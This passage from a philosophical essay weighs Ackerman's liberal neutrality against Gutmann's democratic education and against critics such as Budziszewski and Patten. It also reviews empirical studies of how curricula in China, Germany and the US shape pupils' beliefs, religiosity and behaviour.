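5. Being right wouldn't give them the authority, and the people they overrule have a legitimate interest at stake.
6. So they may not impose neutral schooling without citizens' consent.

In *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education*, Hauptli quotes a stronger statement of the conclusion from Gutmann. She says that enforcing any moral ideal of education, whether liberal or conservative, without citizens' consent "subverts democracy".

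Ackerman's best reply concerns the fourth step. Plato's philosopher-kings claim authority because they know how people should live. Ackerman says nobody, himself included, may claim authority on that basis, so Gutmann is wrong to treat the two claims alike. The difference is real, but it may not impress Ruth's parents. They believe their daughter's soul is at stake, and an official has told them that this is not an admissible reason. They never accepted his claim to know which reasons count, even though he doesn't claim to know more than they do about souls.

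Gutmann faces a version of the same complaint, since majorities can't vote away nonrepression. She doesn't think a decision is right just because citizens made it. In the 1993 essay she rejects the view that democracy has priority over philosophy, which she associates with Richard Rorty and Michael Walzer. She thinks philosophy supports democracy by showing that the best society for us must be one we can "recognize and claim as our own". Like Ackerman, she gives a philosophical argument for limiting what majorities may do.

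The disagreement about authority is therefore partly about how much citizens should decide once the limits are in place. Ackerman's neutrality rule applies to every use of power, including the choice of each textbook and reading list. Gutmann's principles forbid repression and discrimination and leave other decisions to argument and voting. Her case is strongest where reasonable people disagree and a bad decision would not deprive any child of something important. But consent may not settle the matter, because schools help form the citizens who later give it. Brighouse's *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* raises this problem about liberal civic education generally.

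### Budziszewski's attack on neutrality itself

Gutmann's arguments leave Ackerman's restriction on reasons largely intact, but the political theorist J. Budziszewski attacks it directly. He considers Ackerman's book the most impressive attempt to make neutralism coherent, and he chose to criticise its account of education to address neutralism in its strongest form.

On the Underground Thomist page about his book *True Tolerance*, Budziszewski says its main theme is the contrast between two kinds of tolerance. True tolerance requires judgments about good and evil, because a person has to recognise evils before deciding which to put up with, whereas false tolerance involves pretending to suspend those judgments. Budziszewski has since revised his analysis of several issues, including education, but he still stands by many of the book's arguments.

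A comparison with music illustrates Budziszewski's complaint about Ackerman's schools. Teaching children scales, keys and time signatures gives them what they need to write different tunes. Budziszewski accuses Ackerman of treating this sort of teaching as mass production, and he thinks that doing without it would produce noise. The comparison supports Gutmann's point that choice needs some prior training. It is less fair to Ackerman, whose argument for early coherence implies that children should learn some scales first. It also doesn't tell us which scales to teach, and a child who learns only Western ones will find it easier to write a hymn than a raga.

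Budziszewski also objects to Ackerman's vocabulary. For Ackerman, an authoritarian educator exploits a child's cultural dependence to limit her cultural freedom, and only neutral education counts as liberal. These definitions put a patient parish school in the same category as a re-education camp. Budziszewski also argues that the phrase "conception of the good" is ambiguous. If it covers every judgment that one thing is better than another, a teacher can't justify correcting a pupil's arithmetic by saying that accuracy is better than error. If it covers only whole views of how to live, she can praise accuracy, courage and good prose without violating neutrality. Ackerman's theory is much more plausible on the narrower reading, but that reading allows his school to be considerably less neutral than his gardening metaphor suggests.

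Budziszewski objects that neutrality in general makes no sense. In *The Illusion of Moral Neutrality*, published in First Things, he argues that neutralists can't answer "Why be neutral?" without appealing to particular goods, such as social peace or self-expression, which breaks their own rule. He compares neutrality to a square circle, which, unlike a perfect circle, can't even be approximated. If he is right, schools can't be defended as *more* neutral than others.

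This proves too much, at least against Ackerman. Some courts exclude hearsay, roughly a witness's report of what somebody else said out of court. That rule is defended by appeal to the value of accurate verdicts, but it is still coherent, and we can still check whether a judge has followed it. Ackerman's rule likewise excludes a class of reasons. A school board follows it when it rejects a book because pupils can't read the language, but breaks it when it rejects a book because it might tempt them away from "the true faith". Other cases will be much harder, but a board can still follow the rule more or less closely.

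The weaker form of the objection seems right, however. The rule needs a justification, and any justification will rely on values that some people reject. *Politics Without Brackets on Religious Convictions* describes autonomy in Ackerman's work as a nearly all-encompassing good in itself. If the rule rested on autonomy alone, Ruth's parents could reasonably call it one more conception of the good. Ackerman tries to avoid this by offering several independent reasons to accept neutrality. People might accept it because they fear what power does to those who hold it, because they think moral knowledge requires doubt, because they are sceptical about ultimate values, or because they value autonomy. Many citizens could accept at least one of these reasons, including plenty of devout ones who distrust governments. But none of them gives a reason to a parent who is certain of the truth, trusts the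 right people with power and prizes obedience above autonomy.

### The biases Gutmann defends

Gutmann can avoid this difficulty because she doesn't claim to be neutral. Her ideal, which she calls conscious social reproduction, is that citizens decide together how to pass on and change the society they share. Her principle of nonrepression is openly non-neutral, and she says in the 1993 essay that an ideal of neutrality wouldn't be its best defence. The principle forbids repression and also requires schools to develop pupils' capacity to weigh up different ways of life.

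Schools must therefore teach certain virtues. Gutmann thinks schools may legitimately teach these, truthfulness among them, with the aim of making some ways of life more attractive than others. On his website, The Underground Thomist, Budziszewski makes a similar point about rules in general. The rules of baseball favour skill and the rules of education favour knowledge, and each bias is appropriate because of the activity's purpose. To decide which biases are appropriate, Budziszewski calls for judgments about good and evil, while Gutmann asks what citizens need in order to deliberate together.

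She limits how schools may teach these virtues. They should use argument as well as example, and pupils should understand democratic values well enough to think critically about them. She illustrates this with a lesson that the historian Diane Ravitch observed at a public high school in Brooklyn, New York, where the class discussed whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The teacher didn't lecture, but kept asking pupils why they thought so and how they knew, and most of them tried out more than one point of view. Gutmann values the lesson mainly because it makes pupils more willing and able to argue respectfully about politics. The lesson isn't neutral, though, because a family that regards questioning a wartime president as disloyal would have good reason to dislike it, whichever side won the argument.

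Ackerman could teach that lesson too. His rules require people to answer challenges with reasons, not force, so a school that prepares children for his kind of conversation would also have to teach truthfulness, nonviolence and toleration. But Gutmann's essay also lists diligence, compassion and loyalty among the civic virtues that make individual freedom more valuable. A person can give consistent and neutral reasons for his share of the manna while being lazy, cold and disloyal, so Ackerman would have trouble justifying lessons against these faults. Whether this counts for or against him depends partly on the virtue. Many parents would want a school to teach compassion, but teaching loyalty is riskier because somebody has to decide what the pupils should be loyal to.

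In her later essay, Gutmann denies that any value suits every culture equally well, but she thinks some values are defensible from the standpoint of many cultures, if not all. She calls these cross-cultural principles. Ackerman has much the same aim in offering several routes to neutrality. Neither Gutmann nor Ackerman can promise a principle that everyone will accept, though Gutmann is more open about this.

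### Corngold's objection

Corngold also cautions against "value-neutral" sex education, but he criticises Gutmann for the opposite fault from Ackerman's. He agrees with some of her broad recommendations for civic education but thinks her focus on conscious social reproduction leaves too little room for individual children's basic interests, especially their future interest in autonomy. His main example is her willingness to let local communities deny children sex education.

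The example is well chosen because much of what it covers has little to do with being a citizen. A woman who never learned how contraception works can still follow an election, serve on a jury and argue about taxes, but she may find it much harder to decide when to have children, how long to stay in education and whom to live with. If schools owe children only what democratic deliberation requires, a town could leave her ignorant and still have done its duty. Corngold objects that the town would have wronged *her*, even if it did democracy no harm.

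Gutmann can deny that autonomy matters only because it produces good voters, since nonrepression covers more than politics. In 1993 she wrote that schools must enable people to choose rationally, "one might say 'autonomously'", among different ways of life. In her later essay she gives schools two aims, civic equality and the ability to choose one's life, and condemns educators who treat children as mere vehicles for passing on a group's power or culture. She can also ask who would decide what a child's autonomy requires. Citizens disagree about that as well, and experts who may overrule a town whenever they think it has misjudged the matter begin to resemble the philosopher-kings.

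The reply is reasonable but limited, and it makes her position on sex education harder to maintain. If a town drops the course because it doesn't want its daughters to consider any life except early marriage, that looks like plain repression, and Gutmann should forbid it whatever the vote. Another town might drop the course because most families there already teach the subject at home. That reason is much better, yet a girl there whose own parents tell her nothing is no better informed than a girl in the first town. Gutmann could require the second town to ensure that such a girl can learn the facts somewhere else. This would answer most of Corngold's worry about the girl, but a majority could then no longer simply reject sex education, which Gutmann originally allowed it to do.

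## What schooling does to beliefs, preferences and character

Gutmann and Ackerman disagree about how far adults may shape children at school, but neither doubts that schools do shape them. The popular objection to neutral schooling is that every curriculum shapes its pupils' characters and preferences. This is a bolder claim, and Gutmann's list of classroom rules doesn't establish the factual part of it. A boy who sits beside classmates of other races may become more tolerant as a result, or he may still share his parents' views after ten years.

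Families choose schools, so comparing pupils at different schools can't show whether the schools caused the differences between them. If pupils at a Catholic school are more devout than pupils at a nearby secular school, their parents may account for the whole difference. Economists have therefore looked for reforms that changed what schools taught at different times in different places.

Suppose one province introduces a new textbook in 2007 and its neighbour waits until 2009. (The figures are invented.) In the first province, pupils' average trust in officials, on a scale of 1 to 5, rises from 3.0 among those who started in 2006 to 3.3 among those who started in 2007. In the neighbouring province, it rises from 3.1 to 3.2. The book can't have caused the neighbour's rise of 0.1, so that rise is a fair guess at how much trust would have risen in the first province without the book. The remaining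 0.2 is its estimated effect. This method is called difference in differences. The estimate will be wrong if something else affected the trust of the same pupils in the same province at the same time.

### What the lessons contain

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. It openly intended the new books to change what pupils believed. One of the writers described the textbook as "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students". The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one. Pupils who started a year apart in the same province could spend three years on different politics courses.

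For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. As the government had intended, students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were warier of unconstrained democracy and free markets.

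Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average student to between the 54th and 58th percentile of the old distribution. The change was more visible on some questions, such as trust in local government, where the share of students who rated their trust at 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher in the raw answers under the new curriculum.

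The government didn't get everything it wanted. It hoped students would care more about the environment, but if anything they came to care slightly less. Cantoni and colleagues found no clear change in students' national identity, cooperation with ethnic minorities or political activity, though the last result may mean little because the youngest students in the survey had never had a chance to vote. Students did buy fewer stocks and bonds, which fits their new doubts about markets.

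Only 18.6 percent of the students invited to the survey answered it, and they all attended one elite university. To check for bias, the researchers recruited another 347 students in their dormitories, where 78 percent of those approached took part. Among these students, the effects went in the same direction as in the original survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. Students don't seem to have simply given the answers they had learned for their exams, since their answers covered the full range on every question about trust, and the new books had no effect on their trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general.

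The Chinese study can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of framing. The new books contained more information about village elections, which students remembered, and more praise for the system that held them. Either could have raised their opinion of Chinese democracy. The reform was also supposed to bring more discussion into class, but students who had used the new books described much the same teaching as students who had used the old ones. The results are therefore probably due to the books rather than to a change in teaching.

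Children usually get their religion from their families, which might make it harder for a school to influence than trust in officials. The West German constitution of 1949 made religious education a regular school subject, and pupils who finished high school had spent about 1,000 hours on it, compared with 240 on physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began letting families choose a non-denominational ethics course instead. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combines three surveys, covering up to 58,000 adults, to compare people who started primary school before the change with those who started after it.

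People who started school after the reform were less religious as adults, by 7 percent of a standard deviation. The reform lowered the share of people who called themselves religious by 2.9 percentage points, in a sample where about 52 percent did. Prayer, churchgoing and church membership fell by similar amounts. Members of the main German churches pay a church tax, so some people may have left to save money, but that wouldn't explain the drop in prayer. People who had the choice of ethics classes also worked and earned somewhat more and had slightly fewer children.

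With only eleven states, one unusual state can affect the result a good deal. The researchers also don't know who took ethics and who stayed in religion classes, so their 7 percent is an average over everyone who had the choice. The effect on those who switched may have been larger, but the average also includes the effect of religion classes modernising once they had a competitor.

The reform had no detectable effect on people's trust, reciprocity, volunteering, interest in politics or voting. This counts against the view that children need religious instruction to become decent citizens. But Arold and colleagues point out that pupils who dropped religion classes still had lessons about values, so the result doesn't show how they would have turned out without any.

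A third case is the teaching of evolution in the United States, where the framing changed as well as the coverage. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their science standards, which set out what public schools should teach, and 15 reduced it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) uses scores that other researchers had given these standards, ranging from 0 for states that left evolution out or treated it unscientifically to 1 for states that covered it very thoroughly. The scores also took account of creationist jargon and textbook disclaimers.

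In a national test of more than 15,000 public school pupils, raising a standard's score from 0 to 1 increased the share of evolution questions they answered correctly by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32 percent. The effect on adults' beliefs was much larger. Adults who had started high school under a standard scoring 1 were 33.3 percentage points more likely to agree that human beings developed from earlier species than those who had started under one scoring 0. They were also slightly more likely to work in the life sciences.

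The 33-point figure is for a jump from one end of the scale to the other. The estimated rise would be about 8 points for a state that went from 0.5 to 0.75. The figure comes from just over 1,800 people, and its reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. It is a little odd that belief rose so much when knowledge rose so little, although the test questions were hard and the belief question was a simple true or false.

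The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The standards don't bind private schools, and Arold found no gain in knowledge of evolution among private school pupils. Public school pupils did no better on other science topics, so the reforms probably didn't coincide with a general improvement in science teaching. In a separate survey, biology teachers in states with fuller standards reported spending more time on evolution, but they were no more likely to share their own opinion of it with pupils.

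The effect of the lessons depended on a child's religious upbringing. It was large among people raised as mainline Protestants, who tend to hold moderate views on evolution, and smaller among those raised as evangelicals, who often rejected evolution, and those raised without a religion, who mostly accepted it already. In both the 2022 paper and the journal version, Arold (2024), fuller coverage of evolution did not change people's religiosity or politics. This should give some reassurance to parents who fear that a biology course will make their child lose her faith, at least about the average pupil.

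### How teachers run the class

The "hidden curriculum" is what pupils learn from the way a school works rather than from its syllabus. It includes Gutmann's examples of raising hands and handing in homework on time. Followers of the American philosopher John Dewey have long hoped that cooperation in class would produce cooperative citizens. Marxist critics such as Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis have argued that schools train pupils to accept the existing social order. Both groups assume that classroom routines have lasting effects.

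*Teaching Practices and Social Capital* (Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2013) tests part of this assumption. It distinguishes vertical teaching, in which the teacher lectures and pupils take notes, from horizontal teaching, in which pupils work in groups. Its data come from three international surveys, one of which covered 3,934 schools in 25 countries.

Countries with more vertical teaching tend to have less trusting citizens. Differences in teaching style statistically account for almost a third of the variation between countries in the share of people who say others can be trusted. Where constant copying from the board is one standard deviation more common, that share is about 5.7 percentage points lower. Japan and Ireland are exceptions, with plenty of vertical teaching and high trust. The correlation may not be causal, because countries such as Sweden and Greece differ in many ways besides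 their classrooms, and trusting societies may prefer group work.

Algan and colleagues therefore compared classes within the same school, where pupils share a neighbourhood and a head teacher. In some schools, different teachers taught maths and science, so the researchers could also compare the same pupils' attitudes to the two subjects. Group work was still associated with more cooperative beliefs, and the researchers call the effect within schools "sizeable".

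Teachers who use group work might just be better or kinder than their colleagues. To test this, Algan and colleagues checked whether teaching style affected test scores and found that it didn't. They also found that other practices the same sort of teacher tends to favour, such as giving pupils individual help, had no effect on pupils' beliefs about cooperation, so kindness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

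Nobody assigned teachers to classes at random, however, and some of the information about teaching came from pupils, who may remember more group work if they like their classmates. The survey with the best questions about trust in institutions and membership of associations also sampled only one class per school, which ruled out comparisons within a school. The stronger evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that pupils who work with their classmates come to think better of doing so.

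This evidence is still the most direct support here for Gutmann's point about the three Rs. Two teachers could use the same arithmetic book and leave their pupils with different attitudes toward their classmates. But the evidence doesn't show that every routine has such an effect. Algan and colleagues didn't study punctual homework or hand-raising, and some of the practices they did study made no difference.

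### How long children stay

Americans with more schooling attend religious services more often, on average, than those with less, yet attendance fell over the decades when schooling increased. *The Effect of Education on Religion* (Hungerman, 2013) points out that both patterns appear in a single national survey, so a researcher could use that survey to argue that education makes people either more or less religious.

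Hungerman studied Canada, where provinces had changed their laws on how long children must stay at school. He used a sample of 755,386 people from four censuses taken between 1971 and 2001, and allowed for separate trends in each province. An extra year of schooling raised the share of people with no religious affiliation by 4 percentage points.

The share of Canadians with no religious affiliation rose from 4 percent in 1971 to 16 percent in 2001. Average schooling in Hungerman's sample grew by 1.9 years over the same period. If each extra year raises non-affiliation by 4 percentage points, the added schooling could account for 7.6 points of the 12-point rise. This calculation assumes that a year of school affects everybody equally. The laws affected only teenagers who would otherwise have left school, and an extra year may have less effect on pupils who were heading for university anyway.

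The census records religious affiliation, not belief, and it can't show what happened during the extra year of school. These laws also raised people's earnings and changed the jobs they took. If a man who stayed on drifted away from his church because of a biology lesson, that would be an effect of the curriculum, but it wouldn't be if he drifted away because he made new friends or later moved to Toronto for work.

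*Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, a European study using surveys from 2002 to 2013, found that longer compulsory schooling reduced religiosity, attendance at services and prayer. It also made people less likely to believe in lucky charms or take horoscopes into account. According to The Economist (2014), each extra year of schooling cut superstitious practices by 11 percentage points, though two-fifths of respondents still consulted their horoscopes.

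These results bear on the two extra years of school at issue in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Hungerman estimates that two more years of school lowered religious affiliation by about 8 percentage points among the Canadians whom the law kept in class. The Amish live very differently and might respond more, less or not at all. But their fear that high school would lead some of their young people to leave the community was reasonable.

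### One class on eating meat

A much shorter course can also have an effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 university students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a group discussion. The researchers then looked at students' food purchases, which are harder to fake than questionnaire answers.

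In early results from Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019), 52 percent of purchases in both groups included meat before the discussion. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other. Among students who made purchases both before and after, the average fell from 56 to 45 percent.

For most students, the records covered only a few weeks. Daily Nous, in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, reported no sign that meat-eating had gone back up during the two months of monitoring, but two months is a short time to track an eating habit. The records also don't include what a student ate at a friend's house. Other researchers have since found a similar drop, as did *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a second study by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer with 730 students.

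In that second study, the students read an argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. The study shows that a one-sided lesson can change what some adults do, but a class that gave equal time to the opposing case might have had a different effect or none. The students were also old enough to have chosen the course, unlike a ten-year-old.

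### Courses that change little

By contrast, Gutmann writes in her 1993 essay that conventional civics and history courses in American schools have "little impact" on pupils' political knowledge, interest, trust, tolerance or sense that they can influence politics. Her evidence is a chapter by M. Kent Jennings, Kenneth Langton and Richard Niemi in a 1974 book on the politics of American adolescents.

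Langton and Jennings had reached a similar conclusion in 1968, using a national survey of high school seniors. Pupils who had taken civics courses differed very little from pupils who hadn't, though the courses seemed to have more effect on Black pupils. One explanation is that the courses repeated what most white pupils had already heard from their families, newspapers and television.

Niemi later qualified the finding. In a 1998 book, he and Jane Junn analysed a national civics test and found that pupils who had studied civics knew somewhat more about government. But pupils can learn how a bill becomes law without becoming any more tolerant or interested in politics.

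These surveys are weaker evidence than the Chinese or German studies because they mostly compared pupils who had taken a civics course with pupils who hadn't, without a reform to separate the effect of the course from existing differences between the pupils. But if keener pupils chose civics, the comparison should have exaggerated the benefits, and the researchers still found hardly any.

The contrast with China is striking because both sets of researchers asked teenagers or young adults about trust in government. The Chinese pupils took three years of a new course that ended in an important examination, while the American courses were often shorter and less ambitious. Gutmann cites another finding by Jennings, Lee Ehman and Niemi that only a small minority of history and civics teachers made it a major goal to get pupils to think critically about history or politics, so pupils were unlikely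 to learn to do so from most of these courses.

Gutmann concludes that schools should teach civics differently, with more lessons like the Brooklyn discussion of Hiroshima that she admires. That may be right, but her essay contains no measurements of what such lessons achieve, only a description of one good class. Her case against conventional civics rests on national surveys, though the older surveys didn't test whether pupils argued more respectfully.

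Some policies have had the opposite of their intended effect. Cantoni and colleagues mention research by Vasiliki Fouka on how early twentieth-century attempts to assimilate German-Americans backfired. Arold and colleagues mention a study of Indonesia in the 1970s, where Islamic schools reacted against the spread of mass secular education and people became more religious. Parents and clergy can respond to a curriculum, so a government that controls every textbook may still not get the result it wants.

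### Some curricula or every curriculum

Researchers can compare effects on different beliefs by calculating a persuasion rate, the share of people not already holding a view who came to hold it because of what they were taught. If 50 of 100 pupils doubt that officials are honest and a new textbook convinces 4 of those 50, the rate is 8 percent. The median rate across the outcomes in the Chinese study was also 8 percent, though more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20 percent. Earlier research estimated the rate for the American television channel Fox News at about 3 to 8 percent.

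For Germany, Arold and colleagues calculated the share of religious people who lost their religion because of the reform. The share was 6 percent among people who were at least fairly religious and 20 percent among the very religious. The study of evolution teaching implies a rate of 79 percent, but this figure relies on the uncertain 33-point estimate and assumes the largest possible change in the standards. For most contested beliefs, a new curriculum seems to change the minds of a minority of pupils, often a small one.

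Pupils' beliefs changed most on the subjects they were taught. German adults became less religious but no less trusting, and Americans became more likely to accept evolution but no less religious. Behaviour changed less consistently. There were clear effects on prayer, occupations and meat purchases, but not on volunteering or voting.

The evidence about character is thinner still. None of these researchers measured whether pupils became more honest, brave or compassionate. The closest things they measured were cooperation, reciprocity and volunteering, and only cooperation among classmates clearly responded to what happened at school. These studies therefore give little support to the popular claim that every curriculum shapes "character".

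It is also hard to test whether every curriculum has an effect, because a study of a reform measures the difference between two curricula, not the effect of either one. If religion classes change pupils' religiosity by *r* and ethics classes change it by *e*, the German study estimates *r* − *e*. If the difference isn't zero, at least one of the courses has an effect, but we can't tell which. Religion classes may make children more devout, ethics classes may make them less devout, or both.

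Both courses may have an effect even if the difference between them is zero. German pupils were equally trusting with either subject, perhaps because neither taught them trust or because both taught it equally well. So a null result can't refute the claim that every curriculum shapes its pupils. But if no comparison between curricula could refute that claim, such comparisons can't support it either. Researchers also couldn't compare schoolchildren with children who had no upbringing, since a child who isn't at school still learns something at home, at work or on the street.

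Researchers can test whether the choice between two curricula affects what pupils believe or do. The evidence shows that it does for some curricula and some outcomes. Such effects are probably less common than the published studies suggest, because economists tend to study reforms that governments cared about, such as new politics textbooks and the teaching of evolution. They are much less likely to study whether a different algebra book changed pupils' views on marriage.

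Even a few such cases make it hard for a school to keep a promise of neutrality of effect, which would mean leaving every way of life as easy to adopt and keep as before. A German state that offered only religion classes would have had slightly more religious adults than one that also offered ethics, and officials could not show that any third timetable would leave religiosity unchanged. By contrast, requiring one more conventional civics course would probably change most pupils' political attitudes very little, on the evidence Gutmann cites.

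## Three meanings of neutrality and the liberal defences

"Neutral" can describe the reasons for a policy, its results, or the terms on which it deals with different people. Most liberal philosophers accept that lessons change what some pupils believe, and they don't promise that schools will be neutral in their results. They still call certain school policies neutral, which isn't necessarily a contradiction because they may be referring to the policies' reasons or terms.

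In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten separates these meanings by stage of policy-making: a government's intentions, the policy it adopts because of them, and the policy's effects. Neutrality of justification concerns the intentions and requires that the reasons for a policy not assume that one way of life is better than another. Neutrality of effect concerns the effects and requires that a policy leave every way of life as easy to adopt and keep as before. Patten finds both unsatisfactory and proposes neutrality of treatment, which concerns the policy itself and requires a government to accommodate rival ways of life equally, whatever happens to them afterwards.

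In one of his examples, a local authority that used to forbid team sports on a public field now lets any group sign up to play. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers still don't have enough players for a team. The authority has treated both groups neutrally because it has given them the same rights, even though the softball players have gained far more.

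Patten looks for a new definition because each of the older ones gives odd results. Suppose a government makes the majority's religion official without caring whether it is true, because it expects people to respect a state that shares their faith. Its reasons are neutral, yet an established church is about the clearest case of taking sides. Neutrality of effect would rule out the established church, but also almost everything else. Even freedom of religion is bad for dull and unpopular creeds, which would keep more members if nobody could leave.

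### A school district with two communities

Suppose that most families in a school district are secular and the rest belong to a traditional religious community, whose children leave school at 14 to work alongside their parents. The school board is considering a rule that all pupils must stay until 16 and take a year of comparative religion. (The district and its figures are invented.)

Dana, a member of the board, supports the rule because people who leave school at 14 have trouble finding work outside the community if they ever need it, and because neighbours who vote together should know roughly what the others believe. Her colleague Victor hopes the course will cure the traditional children of their superstitions. Both vote for the rule, but only Dana's reasons are neutral.

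It isn't obvious whose reasons count. Patten notes that a policy might pass as neutral if suitable reasons *could* support it. In that case, the board's rule could pass as long as Victor keeps his reasons to himself and Dana writes the minutes. If the board's real motives count, parents have to guess at them, but they can at least check whether the details of the rule fit the reasons the board gives. A concern about jobs, for example, wouldn't explain why the board exempted secular teenagers who study at home.

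The rule almost certainly lacks neutrality of effect. Suppose that 85 in every 100 children from the traditional community now stay in it as adults and that 80 would stay under the new rule, while secular families would lose nobody. Patten counts a way of life as less successful if it has fewer adherents or becomes harder to live. Both would probably happen here, because those who stayed would have fewer neighbours to help with the harvest and fewer people to marry.

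The board could pay for evening classes in the community's faith until the figure returned to 85, since Patten's definition of neutral effects allows for offsetting policies. But it would be managing a religion's membership with money from taxpayers who reject it. It would also have to choose a starting point for its measurements. Keeping the leaving age at 14 seems neutral only because 14 is already the law. If the age had been 16 for decades, a proposal to lower it would look like a favour to the community.

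Whether the rule treats the two communities neutrally depends on details the board controls. If the course covers Christianity, Islam and Buddhism but not atheism or humanism, only the traditional children will hear their own beliefs compared with others. The board can correct this by adding secular views to the syllabus.

The school leaving age is a harder case. Patten compares common schools to a fire service, which protects synagogues along with other buildings and is useful to people of almost every outlook, though he admits that schools are a less pure example. The traditional parents could accept this comparison up to the age of 14 but reject it after that, because two more years in a classroom would help a future accountant more than a future farmer. Patten also allows governments to help different groups in different but comparable ways, such as by building a skateboard park for some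 residents and squash courts for others. Similarly, the board could let any pupil over 14 spend half the week in an apprenticeship. The leaving-age rule would then satisfy neutrality of justification, provided Dana's reasons are the ones that count, and come fairly close to neutrality of treatment, though no version of the rule is likely to have neutral effects.

Patten defends equal treatment by arguing that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the convictions they actually hold. He objects, for example, to a town building an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes, because it makes some residents pay for other people's enthusiasm. This principle gives governments a weighty reason to be neutral, particularly about religion, family, sexuality and art, but other considerations can outweigh it. The principle also doesn't protect ways of life that deny others the same opportunity.

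The argument is harder to apply to children. A six-year-old has hardly any convictions to live by, so if the rule is unfair to anyone now, it is unfair to her parents.

### Why Rawls gave up on equal effects

In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), the philosopher John Rawls asks how people with irreconcilable religious and secular views can support the same constitution. In his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*, the members of a just society all shared one liberal outlook. He later decided that such a society was impossible, because free people go on disagreeing about how to live.

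Rawls thought any just constitution would influence which ways of life kept their followers, and that trying to counteract this was futile. For example, a church that keeps its members by threatening them will shrink once the law protects anyone who leaves. A government could prevent this only by weakening that protection. Rawls therefore abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable and kept neutrality of aim, under which a state doesn't design its institutions to favour any particular doctrine. He was reluctant to use the word "neutrality" because it suggests equal effects.

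In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) considers a believer who rejects constitutional government because of the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the church. If officials replied that the doctrine is false, they would be taking sides in theology. Rawls instead calls it unreasonable to use political power to impose the doctrine, since that power belongs equally to citizens who reject it. The believer may still think the doctrine true. Rawls concedes that there may be no way to avoid implying that it is false, so even his neutrality of aim may involve a judgment about religious truth.

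Rawls asks little of schools. Schouten (2018), in *Political liberalism and autonomy education*, quotes his remarks on religious sects that want to live apart from modern culture. Rawls would require their children to learn about their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that they don't stay out of ignorance or fear. He wouldn't require schools to teach autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life. On this view, the school board could require lessons about freedom of conscience but would need further reasons for the rest of its rule. Rawls knew that even such lessons might lead some children towards a more liberal outlook, and he thought the state might have to accept this with regret.

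The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, thought differently about unequal effects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he discussed Alan Montefiore's definition, under which neutral people do their best to help or hinder each side to an equal degree. A policy can be slightly or grossly uneven, so neutrality in this sense can be, as Raz put it, a matter of degree. A leaving age at which the traditional community lost 2 in every 100 children would be closer to neutral than one at which it lost 5. This is a good answer to Budziszewski's comparison with a square circle, which cannot exist to any degree.

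But it isn't always clear which of two policies is closer to neutral. Suppose that under one syllabus the traditional community would lose 5 in every 100 children and a small pacifist sect would lose none, while under another each would lose 3 in every 100. The board could call the second syllabus more neutral because its largest loss is smaller, or the first because fewer groups lose any children.

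Raz himself didn't want governments to aim at neutrality. He thought people need an adequate range of valuable options to be autonomous, and that a government may have to support some of those options. Patten replies that modern liberal societies already contain thousands of options, and he quotes a later essay in which Raz seems to agree that nearly all societies have enough, though many societies bar some of their people from using them. A girl in the traditional community may have a similar problem, since she can't make much use of options in the next town if nobody has told her about them.

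### Teaching children to choose without urging them to

Harry Brighouse begins with what adults owe to a child like her. He argues that to live well, a person needs a good way of life that she endorses "from the inside". A religious life may be excellent in general but wrong for a particular girl born into it. She will then live well only if she can find another life that suits her. His starkest example is gay teenagers who know no gay people living happy lives. He suggests that this may partly explain why, when he wrote in 1998, gay teenagers attempted suicide several times as often as other teenagers.

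Brighouse concludes that every child should have the chance to learn how to compare ways of life. Along with the usual academic subjects, schools would teach pupils to recognise bad arguments and to understand a range of religious, nonreligious and antireligious views in some detail. They would also teach how people have dealt with moral disagreement, and how some have converted to a religion or lost their faith. Committed believers would probably come in to speak, because Brighouse thinks a child can't autonomously accept or reject a religion without hearing somebody argue for it with some enthusiasm. Pupils would learn that people disagree about how to live, but the school wouldn't teach them that this diversity is good.

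He calls this facilitating autonomy, as opposed to promoting it. A Latin teacher tries to make sure pupils can read Latin but doesn't require them to use it for the rest of their lives. Brighouse's school would likewise teach pupils how to examine their beliefs without pressing them to do so. In the district, a teacher could mark an essay on how well it explains the arguments for and against a religion. If she gave higher marks to pupils who said they had begun to doubt their parents' faith, she would be promoting autonomy, or perhaps only encouraging doubt.

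The distinction between facilitating and promoting autonomy is harder to maintain in a classroom. Brighouse admits that it's hard to teach a sport without suggesting that it is worth playing. Schouten adds that the two approaches may have indistinguishable effects, and that a school with a limited budget strongly implies that the skills of autonomy are valuable when it spends money on teaching them. But the distinction is mainly about the reasons for the lessons, so similar effects don't refute it. Brighouse can still defend the lessons without claiming that an examined life is better for everyone.

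Shelley Burtt, a critic whom Brighouse discusses, makes a different objection. She argues that some religious lives may be possible only for people who don't meet secular alternatives too early or too insistently. If so, lessons meant to help children choose may remove one of their options. This is a good reason to teach comparative religion at 14 rather than 6, but it doesn't show that schools should never teach it.

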